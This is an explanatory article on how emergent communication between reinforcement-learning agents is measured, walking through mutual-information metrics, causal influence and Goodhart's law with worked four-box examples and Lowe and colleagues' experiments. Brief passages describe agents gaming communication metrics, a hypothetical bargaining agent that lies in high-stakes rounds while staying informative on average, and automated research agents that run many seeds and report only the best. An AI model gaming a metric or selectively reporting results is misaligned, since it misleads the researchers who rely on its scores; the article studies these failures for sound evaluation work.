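# When agents are trained on communication metrics: Goodhart's law in learned multi-agent systems

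## Learned communication, and what happens when its measure becomes a target

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, usually neural networks, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent often sees only part of that environment, and the others keep changing their behaviour as they learn. Both problems are easier if the agents can communicate, so researchers give them a channel for messages. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026) surveys the many ways of building one. In research on emergent communication, the symbols start out with no meaning, and any meaning they acquire comes from training.

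It is hard to tell by inspection whether agents have learned to communicate, so researchers compute scores for it. Some have also rewarded agents for scoring well. An agent trained this way can raise its score without communicating any better. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

### How agents learn to use a channel

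In a small game, a prize lies in one of four boxes, each equally likely. One agent, the speaker, sees which box holds the prize and sends one of four symbols. The other, the listener, sees only the symbol and opens one box. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if that box holds the prize and 0 otherwise.

Each agent acts by a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to its possible moves based on what it observes. The speaker's policy maps boxes to symbols, and the listener's maps symbols to boxes. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, describe the general version, a partially observable Markov game. Every agent gets a private observation of the current state and can take environment actions, which affect the world and the rewards, and send messages, which only reach the other agents at the next time step. Sending a message carries no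 penalty, a condition economists call cheap talk.

Learning then works by reinforcement. In REINFORCE, the algorithm that Lowe and colleagues use, each round of play shifts an agent's parameters in the direction

(r − b) · ∇ log π(a | o)

where r is the reward the agent received, b is the reward it had learned to expect, and π(a | o) is the probability its policy gave to the choice a on seeing o. In words, choices that came before a better-than-expected reward become more likely. At the start of the four-box game both agents act at random and find the prize a quarter of the time. Sooner or later the speaker sees box 3 and happens to send symbol B, and the listener happens to answer B by opening box 3. Both habits get a little stronger, which makes the next success more likely. There are 24 ways to pair four boxes with four symbols one to one, and any of them will do as long as both agents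 settle on the same one.

Agents may never settle on what their symbols mean. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) describes an equilibrium in which the speaker babbles and the listener ignores it, so neither gains by changing alone. This equilibrium is stable in some tasks, even though a slight regularity in the babble ought to give the listener something to learn from. Suppose the prize is in box 1 seven times out of ten and in each of the other three boxes one time in ten. A listener that always opens box 1 wins 70% of the time. A symbol should change its choice only if that symbol is more than seven times as likely when the prize is in some other box as when it is in box 1, and a speaker close to random never sends such a symbol. The usual bonus for keeping policies random, which helps agents explore, makes this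 worse. The paper reports that agents often fail to use the channel at all.

The usual evidence that agents are using a communication channel is that their task reward, the reward for doing the job itself, went up after they got one. In the four-box game, that is nearly enough evidence, because no listener can do better than one in four without information from the speaker. But if the listener has to walk through a maze to reach the boxes, a new algorithm may find more prizes than an old one because its agents send better messages or simply because the listener has become better at walking. Lowe and colleagues call reward "only a coarse measure" for this reason. They accept it as adequate where agents only exchange signals, and elsewhere as a sign that the channel has some use, but distrust it for comparing how well two systems communicate. A reward curve also doesn't show what the messages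 are about, which a person monitoring the agents would want to know.

### Entropy and mutual information

Most of the finer measures come from information theory, and two quantities do most of the work. The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A prize that is equally likely to be in any of four boxes has an entropy of 2 bits, and two yes-or-no questions are enough to find it. The lopsided prize, which has a 70% chance of being in box 1, has an entropy of about 1.36 bits, because an observer who knows the odds is less uncertain about where it is.

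Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a message M and an action A,

I(M; A) = H(A) − H(A | M) = Σ p(m, a) log₂ [ p(m, a) / (p(m) p(a)) ]

where H(A | M) is the uncertainty about the action that remains, on average, once the message is known. The fraction compares how often a message and an action occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose an agent has two messages and two actions, and over many rounds the pairs turn up with these frequencies:

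| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Message X | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Message Y | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each message and each action occurs half the time, so if they were unrelated, each message-action pair would have a frequency of 0.25. The two common pairs contribute 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) ≈ 0.271 bits each, and the two rare ones contribute 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) ≈ −0.132 bits each, for a total of about 0.28 bits. The other form of the formula gives the same answer. The action starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, and after the message the odds are 80 to 20, which leaves 0.72 bits. A few tenths of a bit can therefore reflect a large gain in accuracy, since this message raises an observer's correct guesses from 50% to 80%. Lowe and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give the result in nats, so 0.28 bits would be 0.19 nats.

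Neither formula accounts for what a message means or whether it helps. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, written to accompany Claude Shannon's founding work on the theory, Weaver warns that information in this sense "must not be confused with meaning", and that a weighty message and a nonsensical one can carry the same amount. In the four-box game, if the speaker uses a perfect code but the listener misreads it by one place, opening box 2 when the prize is in box 1, box 3 when it is in box 2, and so on round, the listener never finds the prize. The mutual information between symbol and action is still 2 bits, the highest value possible with four symbols.

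### Goodhart's law

Mutual information is therefore a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure, in this case the quality of communication. Proxies are often useful, but they tend to become unreliable when they are used as targets. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a regularity seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

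They call the mildest form regressional, and it affects every imperfect metric. If the metric equals the goal plus some noise, selecting for a high score also selects for high noise. Among fifty pairs of agents, for example, the one with the highest estimated mutual information tends to have an estimate that is too high.

Extremal failure happens when optimizing a metric pushes a system into a region where the metric's old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary speakers, messages that reveal more of what the speaker sees may well be associated with more prizes found. But a speaker with a thousand symbols and a camera can reveal far more by encoding the lighting in the room, which doesn't help anyone find prizes.

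Both of these can arise through selection alone. A causal failure requires an intervention that changes the metric without acting through the goal. Listeners trained on task reward react strongly to messages because the messages help them, but a training term that rewards strong reactions can produce them even when the messages don't help. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which applies the same four categories to learned reward models, gives answer length as its example: good answers may tend to be long because they are informative, and selecting for length then yields long answers that are no better.

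In the last variant, the adversarial one, an agent's goals differ from those of whoever set the metric. In a bargaining game, an agent that benefits from misleading its partner could keep its average informativeness high by being truthful in the many low-stakes rounds, then lie in the few high-stakes ones.

The "adversarial" category covers more than the scheming that its name and that example suggest. It includes what Manheim and Garrabrant call cobra effects, after the (possibly apocryphal) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In their model, a regulator adds the metric to the agent's existing goal, and the agent then pursues both. A researcher does the same by adding an auxiliary loss, an extra training term on top of the task reward. No agent has to want anything or know that a metric exists. "Gaming" a metric means raising the score without raising what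 it stands for, whether or not anyone intends it. The training algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, including empty signalling if that scores well.

The damage from pushing up a metric depends on how the goal and the metric's error are distributed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats the metric as the sum of the goal and this error, which it calls the discrepancy. If both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the goal keeps rising with the metric. When the goal has twice the variance of the discrepancy and the two are uncorrelated, about two thirds of any very high score comes from the goal. The paper calls this case benign, although the metric becomes less useful for ranking the top candidates because its correlation with the goal among them falls towards zero. In the strong case, the discrepancy has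 a heavy tail, meaning that enormous discrepancies are rare but not negligible, and the largest ones occur where the goal is low. Pushing the metric up then drives the goal to its minimum. In the weak case, which lies between these two, the goal stalls below its maximum.

These results concern scores that can grow without limit. Mutual information over a fixed set of symbols can't, so the results don't apply literally to communication metrics. It is still dangerous to optimize a metric if there are ways to score very high that have little to do with the goal, and the earlier example of the misreading listener shows one.

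### Reporting, selecting and training

The same formula can therefore be safe in one paper and misleading in another, depending on the optimisation pressure, which is how hard anything pushes the score upward. The pressure is lightest when a researcher trains agents on task reward and only computes and reports the mutual information afterwards. The score may still be misleading, but training has not favoured agents for which it is.

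Optimization pressure on a score increases when researchers use it to choose which agents to keep. A researcher might train a hundred pairs with different random seeds or hyperparameters (the settings fixed before training) and keep the top scorer. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, uses the term "overfitting tax" to mean that the more candidates a search ranks, the more likely it is that the score overrates the winner. Suppose true quality and measurement error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The top score then overstates the winner's quality by about 1.1 on average with ten candidates, and by about 1.8 with a hundred. The winner's true quality exceeds the average candidate's by the same amounts, so picking it is still sensible, but quoting its winning score as an estimate of its quality is not. Scoring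 the winner again on fresh episodes removes the part of the error that came from a lucky sample, but doesn't correct for a speaker that reliably signals something useless. Selection can also easily happen during reporting. Among the exploits seen in automated research systems, Akhbari lists agents that privately run many seeds and share only the best result.

Training on the score is the most intensive way to use it. Selection can only choose among policies that task reward produced, and policies with perfect but useless signalling may be rare among them. Training on the score changes the policy at every update in whatever direction raises the score, so it can produce a policy that task reward alone would almost never have produced. It is also an intervention in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, so it can lead to causal failures in addition to those that selection brings.

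Within about a year, research on emergent communication went from using metrics to diagnose and compare systems to training agents on them. Lowe and colleagues proposed their measures in 2019 as diagnostics. They distinguished positive signalling, where a speaker's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where a listener's behaviour changes with the messages it receives, and they recommended measuring both. They warned that the metrics "may be exploitable" when used to choose between algorithms, and advised researchers to use a range of them to avoid overfitting. They also mentioned concurrent work that was already training agents with causal influence as an extra reward, so the diagnostic and the training signal developed at the same time.

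Later in 2019, Eccles and colleagues designed measures in the spirit of Lowe and colleagues, but explicitly as "an optimization objective" rather than "an introspection tool". One auxiliary loss pushes the speaker to send different messages in different situations, and another pushes the listener to act differently on different messages. They had good reason to do this, because agents can get stuck in a babbling equilibrium, and if one agent starts to treat the symbols as meaningful, the other has something to learn from. But they noted that most policies that maximise these terms do not earn high reward, and that the problem is worse for listening than for signalling. The four-box game illustrates the listening problem. Suppose the speaker has a perfect code and the listener is rewarded only for reacting to each symbol with a different box. The listener can settle on any of 24 responses.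 One of them wins every time, nine never win, and the average over all 24 is one prize in four, the same as guessing. Eccles and colleagues keep the task reward in the objective and rely on it to pull the agents from arbitrary reactions towards useful ones.

Researchers still train on terms of this kind. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, use a message regulariser inspired by conditional mutual information, designed to make messages reduce uncertainty about future states of the system. The field has not agreed on how to measure the results. *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that there are no standardised metrics for weighing performance against communication overhead, and proposes three new ones, including one based on message entropy. Wittner also calls for standardised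 benchmarks.

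## Choosing a metric: what each one computes and what it leaves out

Most communication metrics score one end of the channel, either the speaker's positive signalling or the listener's positive listening. Lowe and colleagues give both a formal definition. For signalling, they compare all the messages an agent sends in an episode with everything it observes or does in that episode, and any statistical dependence counts. For listening, there must be at least one message m for which

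‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0

Here π(o, m) is the listener's policy when it observes o and receives m, 0 is a blank message, and the bars measure the distance between the trajectories that π(o, m) and π(o, 0) would produce. Both definitions are deliberately loose. A single reaction to a single symbol is enough for positive listening. Most agents with a channel will satisfy both definitions to some degree, which the metrics below are meant to measure.

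Adding a light to the four-box game shows how the metrics differ. The light is red, green, blue or yellow with equal probability, independently of where the prize is. The speaker sees both the prize and the light, 4 bits in all, but can send only one of four symbols, which carries at most 2 bits. The listener still sees only the symbol.

### Scores for the speaker

Speaker consistency is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action:

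SC = Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

To compute the score, an evaluator runs many test games and keeps a table with a row for each message and a column for each action. Each cell counts how often the agent sends message m and then takes action a. Dividing the counts by the number of games gives p(a, m), and the row and column totals of the resulting table give p(m) and p(a). The score is zero, as it should be, for an agent that does the same thing whatever it observes.

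Speaker consistency leaves out the listener and any message about something other than the speaker's next move. The speaker in the four-box game never acts, so its speaker consistency is zero even if it has a perfect code. In that game, the evaluator has to replace the action with the observation and compute I(M; O). *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications, defines speaker consistency with the agent's whole trajectory so far, meaning everything it has seen and done. This definition covers reports about the past but makes the table far larger.

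Mutual information estimated from a finite number of games comes out above zero even when the variables are unrelated, and the excess grows with the size of the table. It is roughly (number of messages − 1) × (number of actions − 1) / (2 × number of games), in nats. With 100 messages and 20 actions, 10,000 games still leave an excess of about 0.09 nats, which would look like a weak signal. A simple safeguard is to shuffle the messages across games, recompute the score and check how far the real score exceeds the shuffled one.

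Continuous messages take this to its limit. Weil, Ekinci and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels*, use a version of speaker consistency that divides the mutual information by its upper bound,

I(A; M) / min{ H(A), H(M) }

so that the result lies between 0 and 1. They compute it separately for each message length and weight the results by how often agents choose that length. They point out that real-valued messages are often unique. Each message then "predicts" the one action that followed it, and the score is 1 whatever the messages contain.

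Their results also show that a signalling score can rise as performance falls. Four agents each see a quarter of a handwritten digit, exchange messages once over a shared channel where messages can collide, and then each guess the digit. When the channel shrank from unlimited capacity to 32 slots and then to 8, the mean return fell from 0.94 to 0.88 to 0.83, while the signalling score rose from 0.66 to 0.75 to 0.83. Ranking the three systems by signalling score would therefore reverse their order by return. Weil and colleagues suggest, perhaps rightly, that agents that send less make their messages more specific to what they see.

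At least two other quantities go by the name of speaker consistency. The original, from Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, averages two terms:

½ [ average over m of (1 − H(a | m)/H_max) + average over a of (1 − H(m | a)/H_max) ]

The first term is high if each message goes with one action, and the second if each action goes with one message. (The printed formula has sums where this one has averages, but only averages keep the score within the stated range of 0 to 1.) Lowe and colleagues describe this score as a normalised version of their own formula, but the two can give very different results. If an agent always sends the same symbol and takes the same action, each is certain given the other. Its score is 1 if the averages cover only the symbols and actions it uses, but its mutual information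 is 0.

*Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines speaker consistency as the cosine similarity between messages that agents send on the same type of event. A speaker that sends the same message on every occasion therefore gets the maximum score. Speaker consistency values from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

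Context independence asks whether each symbol keeps to one meaning. Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, proposed it for games in which a speaker describes a task, such as collecting two yellow blocks, in a string of symbols. The evaluator first lists the concepts that matter, here colours, numbers and types of task. For each concept c, the procedure finds the symbol v_c that most strongly implies it, the one with the highest p(c | v), and then computes

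CI = average over c of p(v_c | c) × p(c | v_c)

IBM model 1, an old machine-translation algorithm, estimates the probabilities from 1,000 episodes. It matches words in one language to words in another without considering word order. A score of 1 means that every concept has its own symbol, used for nothing else.

Synonyms lower context independence even though they don't make messages less informative. If the four-box speaker had eight symbols and used two of them interchangeably for each box, its messages would still carry 2 bits about the prize, but its context independence would be 0.5. A message can also be clear as a whole even if its symbols have no separate meanings. Bogin and colleagues gave each task a fixed random string as a comparison. Listeners learned to solve tasks with eight colours and three numbers from these strings almost every time, yet the strings' context independence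 never exceeded 0.17. The score also depends on the vocabulary size and the number of concepts, so it is only comparable between systems that have both in common.

The score also depends heavily on which concepts the evaluator lists. With four boxes, a speaker that names the colour of the light scores 1 if the listed concepts are colours but 1/16 if they are boxes.

Message entropy, H(M | o), measures how much a speaker's choice of symbol varies when its observation stays the same. Papers often read a low value as a sign that a stable code has formed. But a speaker that sends the same symbol in all circumstances has an entropy of zero, and Lowe and colleagues conclude that the quantity measures neither signalling nor listening. It is really one half of a useful measure:

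I(M; O) = H(M) − H(M | O)

A good code needs messages that vary a lot between situations and little within each one. Entropy within situations captures only the second requirement.

### Scores for the listener

Instantaneous coordination uses the same formula and table as speaker consistency, except that the columns are the other agent's next action. Jaques and colleagues average over all time steps and report the highest value for any pair of agents. They had five agents, which makes 20 ordered pairs, and the maximum of 20 noisy estimates tends to be too high.

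Pooling all games in one table causes a more serious problem, which Lowe and colleagues demonstrate with a counterexample. Two agents each choose one of two actions, and their rewards depend on a payoff matrix that is redrawn at random for every game and visible to both. Agent 1 always announces its action truthfully, and agent 2 always uses the announcement to look up its best reply in the matrix. Over many games, the best reply to either announcement is action 1 half the time and action 2 half the time, so all four cells of the table fill up equally and instantaneous coordination is zero. Yet in half of the matrices, agent 2's best replies to the two announcements differ, so changing the announcement would change its action.

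Instantaneous coordination can also be high when the listener ignores the message. Suppose the listener in the four-box game can see the light too. The speaker sends a symbol for the light's colour, but the listener ignores the symbol and picks a box according to the colour it sees. Message and action still match perfectly because the light's colour determines both, so instantaneous coordination is 2 bits.

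Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, train a small neural network to predict an agent's action from the messages it received, after removing the agent's own contribution to them, and treat the accuracy as a measure of positive listening. This method doesn't need the table, so it suits larger message spaces and works for continuous messages. But the same objection applies, because the classifier only finds correlations, and agents that react to the same prey will seem to listen to each other. Its accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline, since always guessing the most common action may already do well.

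To rule out a common cause, an evaluator has to change the message and leave everything else alone. The causal influence of communication, or CIC, does this. In the version of Lowe and colleagues, it takes these steps:

1. Set up a new test game and fix what each agent observes.
2. For every possible message m, look up the probability that the speaker sends it, p(m) = π_S(m | o_S), and feed it to the listener to get its action probabilities, p(a | m) = π_L(a | o_L, m).
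3. Multiply the two to get p(a, m), and add up over the messages to get p(a), the listener's average behaviour in this game.
4. Compute Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ].
5. Repeat for many games and average the results.

The formula in step 4 is again mutual information. Instantaneous coordination pools the games and computes it once, while CIC computes it within each game and then averages the results. With both announcements weighted equally, CIC in the matrix game is 1 bit in half of the games and 0 in the rest, which averages to 0.5 bits.

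Under the weighting in step 2, the CIC falls as the speaker becomes more reliable. If the speaker's policy is deterministic, then in any given game one message has probability 1 and the rest have probability 0. The listener's average behaviour is then its response to that message, so the CIC is zero. In the four-box game, a team with a perfect code and an obedient listener would score 0. The same team would score 0.24 bits if the speaker sent the right symbol 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time.

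The remedy is to choose the weights independently of what the speaker would do in that game. Bouchacourt and Baroni's message effect, from *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (2019), is built this way. It compares the listener's response z to the actual message with its average response to alternatives drawn from a separate distribution p̃:

ME = Σ p(z | m) log [ p(z | m) / p̃(z) ], where p̃(z) = Σ p(z | m′) p̃(m′)

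Their agents hold conversations, so z includes the listener's reply as well as its choice. They also score each game by whether each agent had a significant effect on the other at least once.

Weighting all messages equally gives the perfect four-box team its 2 bits, but it also counts the listener's reactions to symbols that the speaker never uses. A speaker that always sends the same symbol can't influence anybody, yet an obedient listener would still score 2 bits. Weighting each message by how often the speaker sends it over all games gives the perfect team 2 bits and the one-symbol speaker 0.

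Holding everything else fixed is easy in a game that lasts one round. In longer games the listener's memory also affects what it does, so Jaques and colleagues include the internal state of its network among the things to keep constant. Longer games raise a second difficulty, because a message may have its effect several steps later and the procedure above looks only at the next action. Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few messages and following the listener for a limited stretch of time. Peters and colleagues give a multi-step formula from later work,

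CIC = H(a | τ) − H(a | τ, messages)

where τ is the listener's own trajectory. It measures how much better the listener's actions can be predicted by someone who also knows the messages. The first term requires a second network that has learned to predict the listener without them. If that network is poor, it makes the listener look more uncertain than it is, and the estimated influence is too high.

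Published CIC values can be above zero even when messages have no influence. In the results of Lowe and colleagues, the minimum is 1.386 (ln 4) with four messages and 2.303 (ln 10) with ten, and it occurs when changing the message has no effect. Their average of 1.408 with four messages therefore represents about 0.02 nats of influence.

The message input norm is the overall size of the weights that the first layer of the listener's network applies to messages, so it can be computed without running test games. If the norm is exactly zero and messages have no other way into the network, they can't affect what the listener does. But weights start at random values, and ordinary training need not push unused ones to zero, so the norm will seldom be zero even when an agent ignores messages. Even in agents that hardly reacted to messages, Lowe and colleagues found a norm about as large as the one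 for the payoff matrix.

### The gain in reward

The last measure is the difference in task reward with and without a channel. Lowe and colleagues advise training the agents twice from scratch, once with the channel and once without. Switching the channel off after training is quicker but less reliable, because neural networks often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on. A listener that has never received a row of zeros may perform worse when given one, even if the earlier messages carried no information.

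Agents may be communicating even if having a channel doesn't increase their reward, because agents without a channel may earn the same reward by following a convention, such as always keeping to the right.

A gain in reward shows that the channel is useful, though not always in the way its designer intended. In one of their digit experiments, Weil and colleagues replaced the content of every message with zeros and let the agents choose only its length. These agents did better than others that could choose the content but sent messages of random length, so the length alone was carrying information. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports the gain in reward as its measure of positive listening, which does not separate the listener's reaction from the usefulness of that reaction. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), an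 audit of language models that exchange internal representations instead of text, separates the effect of a message's content from the effect that remains when the receiver gets a message meant for a different example. It argues that task performance and agreement between agents are not enough to establish that content is being communicated.

### What each metric is evidence for

For each metric, Lowe and colleagues summarise whether a positive result is sufficient to show signalling or listening, and whether it is necessary, so that its absence rules them out. An asterisk marks the answers they support with an experiment or a counterexample.

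| Metric | Sufficient for signalling | Necessary for signalling | Sufficient for listening | Necessary for listening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speaker consistency | yes | no | no* | no |
| Context independence | yes | no | no* | no |
| Message entropy | no | no | no* | no |
| Instantaneous coordination | no | no | yes | no* |
| Message input norm | no | no | no* | yes |
| Gain in reward | yes | no | yes | no |
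| Qualitative analysis | yes | yes | no* | no |
| CIC | no | no* | yes | yes |

Qualitative analysis here means inspecting which messages agents send in which situations. They advise always measuring both CIC and the gain in reward, and adding other metrics depending on the question.

Two entries are overstated. Positive instantaneous coordination is sufficient for listening only if the two agents share no information that could drive both the message and the action, as the visible light example shows. Positive CIC is necessary for listening only if its weights don't come from a near-deterministic speaker and its time horizon is long enough to include the effect. Someone who runs the published procedure on a well-trained team and gets a CIC of zero should check the weights before concluding that the listener ignores messages.

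The table also omits a third property, whether the communication is any good. Signalling and listening are both necessary for communication, but a team that scores highly on both may still communicate badly.

### Four protocols

Four protocols for the four-box game test that assumption. "Obeys" means the listener opens the box whose number matches the symbol. Signalling information is I(M; O), the mutual information between the symbol and everything the speaker sees. Influence is CIC with all messages weighted equally.

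| Protocol | Speaker's symbol | Listener | Signalling information (bits) | Influence (bits) | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | location of the prize | obeys | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| B | colour of the light | ignores it | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | random | obeys | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
| D | colour of the light | obeys | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |

B fails only the listening test and C fails only the signalling test, so an evaluator who uses both tests will catch them. D gets the highest possible score on both, because its speaker accurately reports what it sees and its listener acts on every message. But the messages are about the light, so the team wins only as often as it would by guessing.

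Neither formula contains the reward, so information about the light counts as much as information about the prize. A speaker that follows a fixed code gets the full 2 bits whenever it uses all four symbols equally often, which means assigning four of the 16 combinations of box and colour to each symbol. Of the 63,063,000 ways to do that, 24 reveal the location of the prize in every game, and most of the others reveal part of it. With a code picked at random from the whole set, the best possible listener would win about 49% of the time, which is better than guessing but still far short of A.

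An evaluator who knows that only the location matters can compute the mutual information between the symbol and the location, which is 2 bits for A and 0 for D. This is the right metric where it can be computed, which is easy with four boxes but hard when the speaker sees camera images and nobody can list in advance which details are relevant. It also fails to detect the problem with the listener from the previous section that misreads a perfect code by one place. That listener never wins, but it still gets 2 bits for information about the location and 2 bits for influence.

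Reward exposes all these failures in the four-box game, but in a richer environment it also depends on the agents' other skills.

### Whether the message helped, and whether the listener judged it

Weil and colleagues build usefulness into their listening score. Their agents choose a digit twice, once before receiving any messages and once after, and the score is the proportion of decisions that changed from wrong to right. To compute it, the evaluator must know the correct answer, and the agents must have learned to decide without messages and carry no memory from the first choice to the second.

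In the four-box game, with a listener that opens box 1 when it has no message, the score is 0.75 for A and 0 for B. It is 0.19 for D, because in 3 games out of 16 the colour happens to send the listener to the right box instead of a wrong one. The score leaves out another 3 games out of 16 in which the colour sends the listener to a wrong box instead of the right one. Subtracting these gives D the correct score of 0 and leaves A's score unchanged.

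The score also depends on how well the agents do before they read their messages. In the digit task, agents trained without a channel were wrong about 18% of the time. Agents trained with an unlimited channel had a listening score of 0.26, so they must have been wrong at least 26% of the time before reading their messages. Part of their score therefore came from correcting mistakes that agents trained without a channel would not have made.

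Peters (2025) raises a different objection, about what CIC treats as good listening. The paper, *Humanlike Emergent Language in Multi-Agent Systems*, a doctoral project presented at the multi-agent conference AAMAS, argues that such metrics highlight "order-following behavior". They relate the message received to the action that follows, but do not measure whether the listener assessed the message, rejected it or reinterpreted it using what it already knew.

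The four-box game can be used to quantify the objection. Suppose that box 2 is open and the listener can see that it is empty. A listener that obeys every symbol, including the one for box 2, has an influence score of 2 bits. Another listener obeys the symbols for boxes 1, 3 and 4, but treats the symbol for box 2 as a mistake and picks one of the other three boxes at random. Its score is 1.19 bits. The second listener is better, but any procedure that selects for influence would discard it.

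In their survey, Peters and colleagues similarly conclude that the best value for metrics of emergent language in general probably lies somewhere between the minimum and maximum, at a point that varies with the system and its purpose. For positive listening, nobody has yet said how to find that point. Peters plans a metric that would give credit for evaluating a message as well as for acting on it, but the 2025 paper leaves this to future work and gives no formula.

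## Checking whether a high score can arise without communication

Protocols B, C and D are invented, but Lowe and colleagues found a protocol closely resembling B in agents that they had trained on task reward alone. The speakers' messages predicted the speakers' own next actions, while the listeners hardly reacted to the messages.

### The matrix games

In these games, two agents each pick an action, and each has its own payoff table giving its reward for every combination of actions. Their interests therefore overlap only in part, but both agents see both tables. Before they act, one agent sends a symbol, and the other sees it and replies with its own. Both then act at once. A randomly chosen agent sends the first message, and the agents remember nothing from one round to the next.

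The games had 2, 4 or 8 actions per agent, with 4, 6 or 10 symbols respectively. Lowe and colleagues trained the agents with REINFORCE for 250,000 episodes, using ten random seeds for each size, and then tested them on 1,000 games per seed. The training objective contained the task reward, the usual small bonus for random policies and a term for learning what reward to expect, but no communication metric.

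When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, no signalling emerged. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, speaker consistency was 0.000. Agents with partly shared interests settled on a single action, which left them nothing to announce. To make the agents harder to predict, the researchers then drew new payoffs for every round from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3. With random payoffs, three metrics suggested that the agents were communicating (speaker consistency and entropy are in nats):

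| Metric | Messages | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speaker consistency | learned | 0.187 | 0.476 | 0.541 |
| | random | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| Message entropy | learned | 1.116 | 0.934 | 0.855 |
| | random | 1.386 | 1.789 | 2.298 |
| Context independence | learned | 0.408 | 0.369 | 0.182 |
| | random | 0.137 | 0.057 | 0.021 |

Even the lowest speaker consistency for learned messages, 0.187 nats, is about the same as in the earlier two-message example, where correct guesses rose from 50% to 80%. A plot of the learned policies in the smallest game also showed one agent clearly announcing its next move. Such an announcement could plausibly help both agents whenever their interests overlap, because each needs to predict its partner's action to earn a high reward, and changing payoffs make that harder.

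### Messages that never arrive

Lowe and colleagues tested this explanation by training agents in the same games but replacing every message with a random symbol before either agent saw it. A speaker's choice of symbol therefore could not affect anyone's behaviour or reward. They also tried two changes to the agents that help explain the result.

| Training condition | Speaker consistency (2, 4, 8 actions) | Average reward (2, 4, 8 actions) |
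| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.202, 0.510, 0.541 | 1.43, 1.63, 1.12 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198, 0.487, 0.597 | 1.42, 1.60, 1.13 |
| Message output not trained | 0.171, 0.428, 0.686 | 1.39, 1.65, 1.07 |
| Separate networks for acting and speaking | 0.028, 0.124, 0.020 | 1.41, 1.58, 1.12 |

(The normal scores differ slightly from those in the first table because these come from the last 10,000 games of training.)

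Scrambling the messages made no detectable difference to speaker consistency or reward. The small gaps in speaker consistency are well within the standard errors of about 0.04 to 0.09. Agents whose messages never arrived "announced" their actions as reliably as agents with a working channel, so the announcements can't have emerged because they were useful.

### How shared features produce a signal

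The cause was the network's design. Each agent used one network to compute features from what it saw, and two separate output layers turned these features into an action and a message. The action layer can only separate features with straight boundaries, so to act well, the network has to learn features that place games calling for different actions in different regions. The message layer receives the same features, so its choices tend to differ between those regions too, even if its own weights are random.

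For example, suppose one feature is +2 when the agent is about to take action 1 and −2 when it is about to take action 2. An untrained message output with two symbols, X and Y, happens to put a weight of 0.7 on this feature. The log-odds of sending X are then +1.4 before action 1 and −1.4 before action 2, so the agent sends X 80% of the time before action 1 and 20% of the time before action 2. If the two actions are equally common, speaker consistency is 0.19 nats. A weight of −0.7 would swap the symbols and give the same score. The score would be close to zero only if the weight were close to zero.

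The two changes to the agents support this account. Speaker consistency persisted when reward did not train the message output. In the largest game, it had its highest average under this condition, 0.686, though the difference from normal training could be noise. With separate networks, speaker consistency fell sharply. In the game with four actions it was still 0.124, about a quarter of its normal value, so Lowe and colleagues' statement that it "completely disappears" is too strong for that game. Some correlation may remain because the separate message network still takes as input the payoffs that determine the action.

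Speaker consistency therefore correctly detected positive signalling. The mistake would be to conclude that the agents were communicating.

Even an accidental signal might be useful to a listener, so Lowe and colleagues also asked why the agents ignored it. They trained small networks, called probes, to predict an agent's action from what its partner could see. Leaving out the message did not significantly reduce the probes' accuracy, whether they read the partner's raw input or its internal features. The payoff tables already contained the information in the messages.

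The scrambled condition guarantees this redundancy. A speaker never sees the symbol it actually sent, so its action can't depend on that symbol. The two are related only through what the speaker saw, which the listener also saw. Mutual information between message and action is therefore positive across all games but zero within each one. Measuring how much the message adds to what the listener already knows would correctly give zero.

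### How far the result generalises

The same pattern appeared in a repeated version of the game, where the agents remembered the last five rounds and learned with A2C, an algorithm that here also counted rewards from later rounds. For the three sizes of game, speaker consistency was 0.169, 0.130 and 0.269 with normal messages and 0.195, 0.127 and 0.208 with scrambled ones. With separate networks, it fell almost to zero at every size this time, to 0.016, 0.019 and 0.000.

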